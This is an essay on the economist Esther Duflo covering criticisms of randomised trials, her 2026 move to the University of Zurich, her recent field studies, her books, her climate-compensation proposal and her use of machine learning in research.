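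In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright point out that randomisation makes two groups alike only on average, over many imaginary repetitions. A single draw can still be lopsided, and a few extreme cases can distort the result. This matters for the Hyderabad study, where a handful of businesses accounted for the whole average gain in profits. They also argue that even a correct average is of little use to a government elsewhere unless it knows why the programme worked and whether the same conditions hold there. They want economists to keep running trials, but to use them as one part of an explanation, alongside theory and other evidence.

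Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur tried to measure the problem in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (2015), using microcredit among other examples. They found that a policy maker would often predict a programme's effect better from ordinary, possibly biased local data than from a trial in another country.

One answer is to repeat the trial in several places, as Duflo and others did with microcredit. Meager found that about 60 percent of the apparent differences between the seven studies' results were due to chance, which left less real variation than Pritchett and Sandefur had thought. This largely answers the criticism for microcredit, because the trials do help to predict one another's results. But it took seven trials, and few programmes are tested that many times.

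Duflo gave her other answer in *The Economist as Plumber*, a 2017 lecture to the American Economic Association. In her comparison, an engineer designs a machine from general principles, and a plumber installs it in a particular house, watches for leaks and adjusts it, because theory gives little warning of which details will matter. She argues that economists who advise governments should work like plumbers and use experiments to test details such as how people apply for a benefit or how money passes from one office to the next.

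This describes well what happened with Pratham's teaching method, which failed in ordinary classrooms until further trials showed that it needed protected time. It is also a concession to much of what Deaton and Cartwright say, since a plumber is needed because the first result does not carry over by itself. Plumbing couldn't solve the problem with the scheme for Rajasthan's nurses, which worked until the government chose to stop enforcing it. Duflo and colleagues write that solutions might be possible in government schools "given political will", which their trial could not create.

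### Are the questions too small?

Pritchett, who spent many years at the World Bank, has a more basic objection. In *Randomizing Development* (2020), he argues that the great reductions in poverty came from national development, meaning a more productive economy and a capable state. If he is right that even the best anti-poverty programmes achieve very little by comparison, a generation of talented economists has been working on minor questions.

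Duflo's own first major study gives him some support. She calculated that Indonesia's new schools would probably not have paid for themselves without the country's rapid growth.

In their 2019 book *Good Economics for Hard Times*, she and Banerjee reply that economists have no dependable recipe for growth but do know ways to improve the lives of poor people now. *The Economist as Plumber* adds that large reforms are made up of details and can fail because of them. Her Nobel lecture, published in revised form as *Field Experiments and the Practice of Policy* (2020), argues more broadly that many experiments together can change how governments make policy.

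The reply is convincing as a defence of the programmes. A charity that can teach a child to read for a few dollars has no reason to wait until someone works out how to make the economy grow. The reply is weaker as an answer about where economists should spend their time. Not knowing what causes growth is a reason to study it harder, and researchers can't run a randomised trial of a country's exchange-rate policy. Duflo has studied large questions by other means, as in her work on dams, but the network she helped to build exists to run trials.

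### Is it right to experiment on poor people?

Deaton also raised an ethical objection in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* (2020). Better-off, better-educated people nearly always run these trials on poorer people. He asks whether the subjects have really agreed, and who gains from the results.

A more familiar worry is that a trial withholds help from the comparison group. Duflo reasonably answers that charities and governments seldom have enough money to reach everyone at once, and that a lottery is at least as fair a way of choosing as an official's preference. In a 2007 guide to running trials, she, Rachel Glennerster and Kremer also recommend designs in which everyone eventually gets the programme, or in which each group gets a different part of it. The Vadodara schools, which took turns by grade, are an example. Governments also often try untested policies on poor people, usually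 without measuring the results.

The question of consent remains, because a fair lottery can decide who bears a risk without showing that they agreed to it. Nobody in Hyderabad had to take a loan, but households did not choose whether their neighbourhood would enter the lottery, and debt can do harm. In 2010, reports of suicides linked to heavy borrowing helped cause a crisis in the state's microfinance industry. According to a footnote in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the institute that organised the experiment had no ethics board at the time, though two American universities approved the later data collection and analysis. In Rajasthan, teachers in the camera schools could lose up to half their former pay, a loss that Seva Mandir capped at 500 rupees a month, partly on ethical grounds.

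## What has she done since the Nobel, and where does she work now?

In July 2026 Duflo became Lemann Foundation Professor of Economics at the University of Zurich. Her husband, Banerjee, took up a matching chair. They still lead J-PAL together, and she has two other posts in Paris.

| Post in December 2026 | Since | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Lemann Foundation Professor, University of Zurich | July 2026 | Research, teaching and leading a new centre |
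| Co-director of J-PAL | 2005, after founding it with others in 2003 | Directing the research network |
| Chair of Poverty and Public Policy, Collège de France | 2022 | Public lectures |
| President, Paris School of Economics | In post by October 2025 | Chairing the board |

*About Esther Duflo*, a profile from the American Academy of Political and Social Science, dates the end of her MIT chair to 2026, 27 years after she joined the faculty. An MIT spokesperson said she would stay on as a Professor of the Practice and help run the master's programme that grew out of J-PAL's online courses, according to *Nobel-winning economics professors Banerjee and Duflo to join the University of Zurich* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Banerjee was to spend part of each academic year at MIT.

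Duflo returned to teaching at the Collège de France in September 2026 after a two-year break. The Collège awards no degrees, and anyone may attend its lectures. It had first announced a course on climate justice, but she lectured on France instead. According to the Collège de France's *Solidarité et politiques publiques face aux défis contemporains* (2026), the course covers slow growth, schools and public health, and draws on research from France and similar countries to find remedies. In November the alumni of the Paris School of Economics invited her to speak in an amphitheatre named after Daniel Cohen, the professor who had persuaded her to take up economics in 1992, according to PSE Alumni's *A conversation with Esther Duflo*.

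From 2017 to 2022 she edited the *American Economic Review*, the journal that had published her study of the Indonesian schools. Her curriculum vitae lists her, without dates, as founding board chair of the Fonds d'innovation pour le développement, a French government fund that pays for tests of new ways to reduce poverty and helps expand the successful ones. She also lists seats on economic advisory councils in South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.

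### Why Zurich?

The University of Zurich announced the appointments on 10 October 2025 in *Nobel Laureates Duflo and Banerjee to Join UZH*. The Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian charity chaired by its founder, the billionaire investor Jorge Paulo Lemann, gave 26 million Swiss francs, about $33 million. The gift pays for both professorships and for a Lemann Center for Development, Education and Public Policy. It also covers small-scale tests of new policies, as well as scholarships and visits for Brazilians, according to the Lemann Foundation's *Under the leadership of Nobel Prize–winning economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee*. The foundation already supported centres at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia, Illinois and Oxford.

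The centre will study education, inequality and public administration, with a focus on Brazil, and will offer new master's courses. Duflo and Banerjee also plan to bring J-PAL's training alliance, ADEPT, to Zurich. ADEPT offers online classes and admits students who do well to a residential course, which gives people who did not attend a famous university a route to admission.

In March 2026, before either had started in Zurich, they headlined three events in Brazil to launch the Lemann Collaborative. J-PAL's *April 2026 LAC Quarterly Newsletter* describes it as a long-term collaboration between J-PAL, the university and the foundation. J-PAL's *April 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter* lists its aims as applied research, training for public officials and the expansion of ADEPT, which closely match the centre's aims. The foundation promises to respect the centre's independence. This will matter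 because the foundation campaigns to improve Brazilian schools, and the centre may evaluate policies that its funder favours.

Several newspapers connected the move with American politics. Parthiban (2025), in *Nobel laureates Esther Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee to leave MIT*, discussed it in the context of the Trump administration's disputes with universities over research money. In March 2025 Duflo had co-signed an article in *Le Monde* that criticised the administration's attacks on scientific research and academic freedom. The Tech also names professors who left Yale and Northwestern over such concerns.

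The university's announcement gives no political reason for the move. It quotes Duflo as saying the centre "will enable us to build on and expand our work". The timing makes a political connection plausible, but two endowed chairs and a new centre would have been attractive in any year. The couple also knew the department well. Its head, Florian Scheuer, had been their student, and Duflo had sat on the advisory board of its UBS Center since 2018.

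### The end of USAID

The US government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025. The agency had paid for trials and could act on their results in many countries at once. Dean Karlan, one of J-PAL's first affiliated professors, became USAID's chief economist in 2022 and tried to move its money towards programmes backed by good evidence. He resigned as the government dismantled the agency.

Ogden writes that much of the machinery for using evidence in policy "is now destroyed or faces a highly uncertain future". He compares the damage to Kremer's O-ring theory, under which one bad part can ruin everything in some kinds of production. The theory is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. For example, a trial of a new vaccine scheme is of little use if nobody remains to pay for the vaccines.

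J-PAL's *The Evidence Effect* argues that evidence is worth more to governments and donors with less money, because they need to choose more carefully. This is good advice for an official dividing up a smaller budget, but it does not replace the lost money. J-PAL's network has kept growing, adding 29 affiliated professors in the summer of 2025. By October 2026, the World Bank, which still has a great deal to spend, had named Kremer, one of the three laureates, its chief economist.

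### Research since the prize

Duflo has kept running trials, and some of her recent papers return to old questions with many more years of data. In *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (2021), Duflo, Banerjee and Garima Sharma followed very poor families in West Bengal for ten years. A charity had given a randomly chosen group of them an asset such as livestock, along with training and a small allowance for the first months. The benefits grew for seven years and lasted through the tenth, when recipients' consumption was 0.6 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's. Many had moved into better-paid wage work, often by migrating. The theory of the poverty trap would predict such lasting gains if one large push had got the families out, whereas the gains from Pratham's remedial lessons were short-lived.

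During the pandemic, Duflo applied her method in the United States. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, she and a large team of economists and doctors ran Facebook video ads in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home. The team randomly chose which areas would see more of the ads. Those areas then recorded 3.5 percent fewer infections. The effect was small, but the short videos cost little to show.

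Another study sought to get more children vaccinated in the Indian state of Haryana by testing 75 combinations of text-message reminders, small payments to parents and the use of local people to spread the word. With so many combinations, the one that looks best may just have been lucky, so the researchers developed a method that pools similar combinations, drops ineffective ones and corrects the estimated effect of the best one for luck. The best combination raised vaccinations by 44 percent. It used reminders, payments that rose with each vaccine and messages passed on by villagers whom their neighbours considered good at spreading news. Leaving out the payments led to fewer vaccinations but more per dollar.

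In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Duflo and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Posing as customers, the researchers bought odd quantities of goods and watched the children work out the bill. Nearly all of them could do this, but they failed at equally simple or simpler sums in the form that schools use. Children at nearby schools who had never worked as sellers did better on the abstract sums, but only 1 percent could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. The researchers ruled out memorised prices and help from others as explanations, so the working children did have arithmetic skills, which schools were not using.

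### Two books for the general reader

Duflo and Banerjee wrote *Poor Economics* (2011) partly in response to a dispute about aid. Jeffrey Sachs, whose team had employed her in Moscow, wanted rich countries to give far more, while the economist William Easterly thought aid did more harm than good. Duflo and Banerjee argue that this debate is too general, because aid pays for many different things and it is possible to find out which of them work.

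One of their examples comes from villages around Udaipur, where about 6 percent of young children had all their basic vaccinations. Reliable monthly vaccination camps raised this to about 18 percent. Adding a kilogram of lentils for each visit, and a set of metal plates when the course was complete, raised it to nearly 40 percent. The gifts also lowered the cost of each fully vaccinated child, because the camps had to pay their nurses whether or not anyone came. The authors conclude that parents had been putting off something whose benefits they could not see, as people everywhere do, and were not firmly against vaccination.

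The book won the Financial Times and Goldman Sachs prize for business book of the year, and the authors published a revised edition with two new chapters in 2025. Duflo has also drawn on some of the same ideas for ten French picture books with the illustrator Cheyenne Olivier, on subjects such as illness, skipping school and village elections. Indian publishers have published versions in six languages.

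*Good Economics for Hard Times* (2019) covers subjects that divide voters in rich countries, including immigration, trade and inequality. Its central idea is that economies are "sticky". When a factory closes, most people stay where they are, although textbook models assume that workers move to wherever the jobs are. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the authors contrasted this with an Indian minister's claim that half of Bangladesh would leave if India offered Bangladeshis citizenship. People's reluctance to move is a reason to fear mass immigration less, and it helps explain why imports can ruin a town for decades.

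They want governments to spend much more on people who lose their jobs, but they doubt that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be enough in rich countries. People also want meaning in their lives, as Banerjee says in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Esther Duflo & Abhijit Banerjee*, and a basic income does not provide it. The book is more favourable to a basic income in poor countries, where a small sum buys more and governments struggle to identify who is poor.

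Duflo ran the trial of vaccination camps that she writes about, but when she and Banerjee write about trade and immigration, they mostly report other people's research. Little of that research is experimental, and their policy advice depends more on their own judgement. Readers have less reason to defer to them on these subjects, though the evidence that workers seldom move is strong.

### A bill for climate damage

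Climate change is "a problem from hell politically", Duflo told the *New Statesman* in June 2022. Rich countries have caused most of it, while the heat will kill mainly people in poor ones. In 2024 Duflo put a price on this, telling the *Financial Times* that the rich world owed poor countries a "moral debt" of about $500 billion a year. The calculation is short:

*14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year × $37 per tonne ≈ $518 billion a year*

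The first number is roughly what the United States and Europe emit. The second comes from research by the economist Michael Greenstone and others, who estimated how many people one more tonne will eventually kill by warming the planet, and put a money value on their lives. It is very uncertain. The $37 figure is based on the world's emissions staying high. If they are moderate, the same research gives about $17, and the debt falls to around $240 billion. But the estimate covers only deaths, not ruined harvests or flooded homes.

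To raise the money, Duflo proposed two taxes to the G20 group of large economies. One would take 2 percent a year of the wealth of the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. The other would raise the minimum tax on the profits of large multinational companies from 15 percent, the rate more than 130 governments had agreed on, to 18 percent. Lemann, whose fortune now funds her chair, would presumably owe the wealth tax.

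Governments are the main obstacle. Janet Yellen, then the US treasury secretary, said in May 2024 that she did not support a global tax on billionaires with the proceeds shared between countries. In 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from important parts of the existing 15 percent minimum tax, which made it less secure than when Duflo suggested building on it. If only some countries tax the very rich, they can move to countries that don't. A government that collects the money will also face voters who want it spent at home.

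Duflo justifies the payment by arguing that polluters should compensate their victims, but a billionaire's wealth is a poor measure of how much carbon anyone has emitted. A carbon tax would fit that principle much better, but it would also fall on ordinary drivers and households, and France's yellow-vest protests of 2018 began over a fuel tax. Taxing the very rich makes sense if the aim is to tax those who can most easily pay.

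Banerjee, Duflo and Greenstone's *Just Economics*, due out on 19 January 2027, proposes that rich countries compensate poor ones for continuing harm and that poor countries cut their emissions in return. Duflo set out the plan in a lecture in Zurich that the University of Zurich's *Esther Duflo Keynote* summarises. Countries that joined would commit to pricing carbon. Most of the money would go straight to households, with some for local projects and for governments hit by disasters. The payments would be "foreseeable, automatic, immediate and regular", so that a family in a heatwave would not have to wait for a donors' conference.

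The direct payments are the part of the plan closest to her own research. In Morocco, she and her colleagues found that small payments to parents, described as help with education but with no conditions attached, kept children in school at least as well as payments that required attendance.

Because emissions are growing fastest in poorer countries, the bargain gives rich countries a reason to pay that the moral debt did not. But if the money is compensation for deaths, the victims should receive it whether or not their government taxes carbon. Under the bargain, a family could lose its payment because its government refused to join.

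Both sides would also have to trust each other for decades. In 2009 rich countries promised poor ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, about a fifth of what Duflo is asking for. They reached the target two years late, and much of the money came as loans.

### Automation and machine learning

In *Good Economics for Hard Times*, Duflo and Banerjee warn that a company may replace a worker with a machine that does the job no better, because employers pay tax on wages but not on robots. They discuss a tax on robots, though it is hard to define one that companies couldn't easily avoid. They wrote this in 2019, largely with industrial robots in mind, but the same tax advantage applies to software that replaces office workers.

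In her own research Duflo uses machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data, to improve estimates of cause and effect. With Victor Chernozhukov and others she developed a method (2018) for studies in which people who received a programme differ in many ways from those who did not:

*outcome − predicted outcome = θ × (treatment − predicted treatment) + error*

The computer uses all the available background data to predict each person's outcome and their chance of receiving the programme. The researchers then compare the differences between these predictions and what actually happened to estimate θ, the effect of the programme. They train the predictions on one part of the data and use them on another, to avoid fitting the quirks of particular people. The method fails if something important is missing from the data, which is why Duflo still uses randomised trials. In a 2025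 article, she and three co-authors use machine learning within a trial to find out who benefits most, again checking the predictions on people whose data were not used in training.

She is also working with the physician and economist Ziad Obermeyer on artificial intelligence that checks recordings from handheld heart monitors in rural India for signs of an earlier heart attack. Many villagers who have had one never learn of it. By May 2026 the journal *NEJM AI* had asked the team to revise its paper. Even accurate screening would help patients only if they then reached a clinic and kept taking their medicine.
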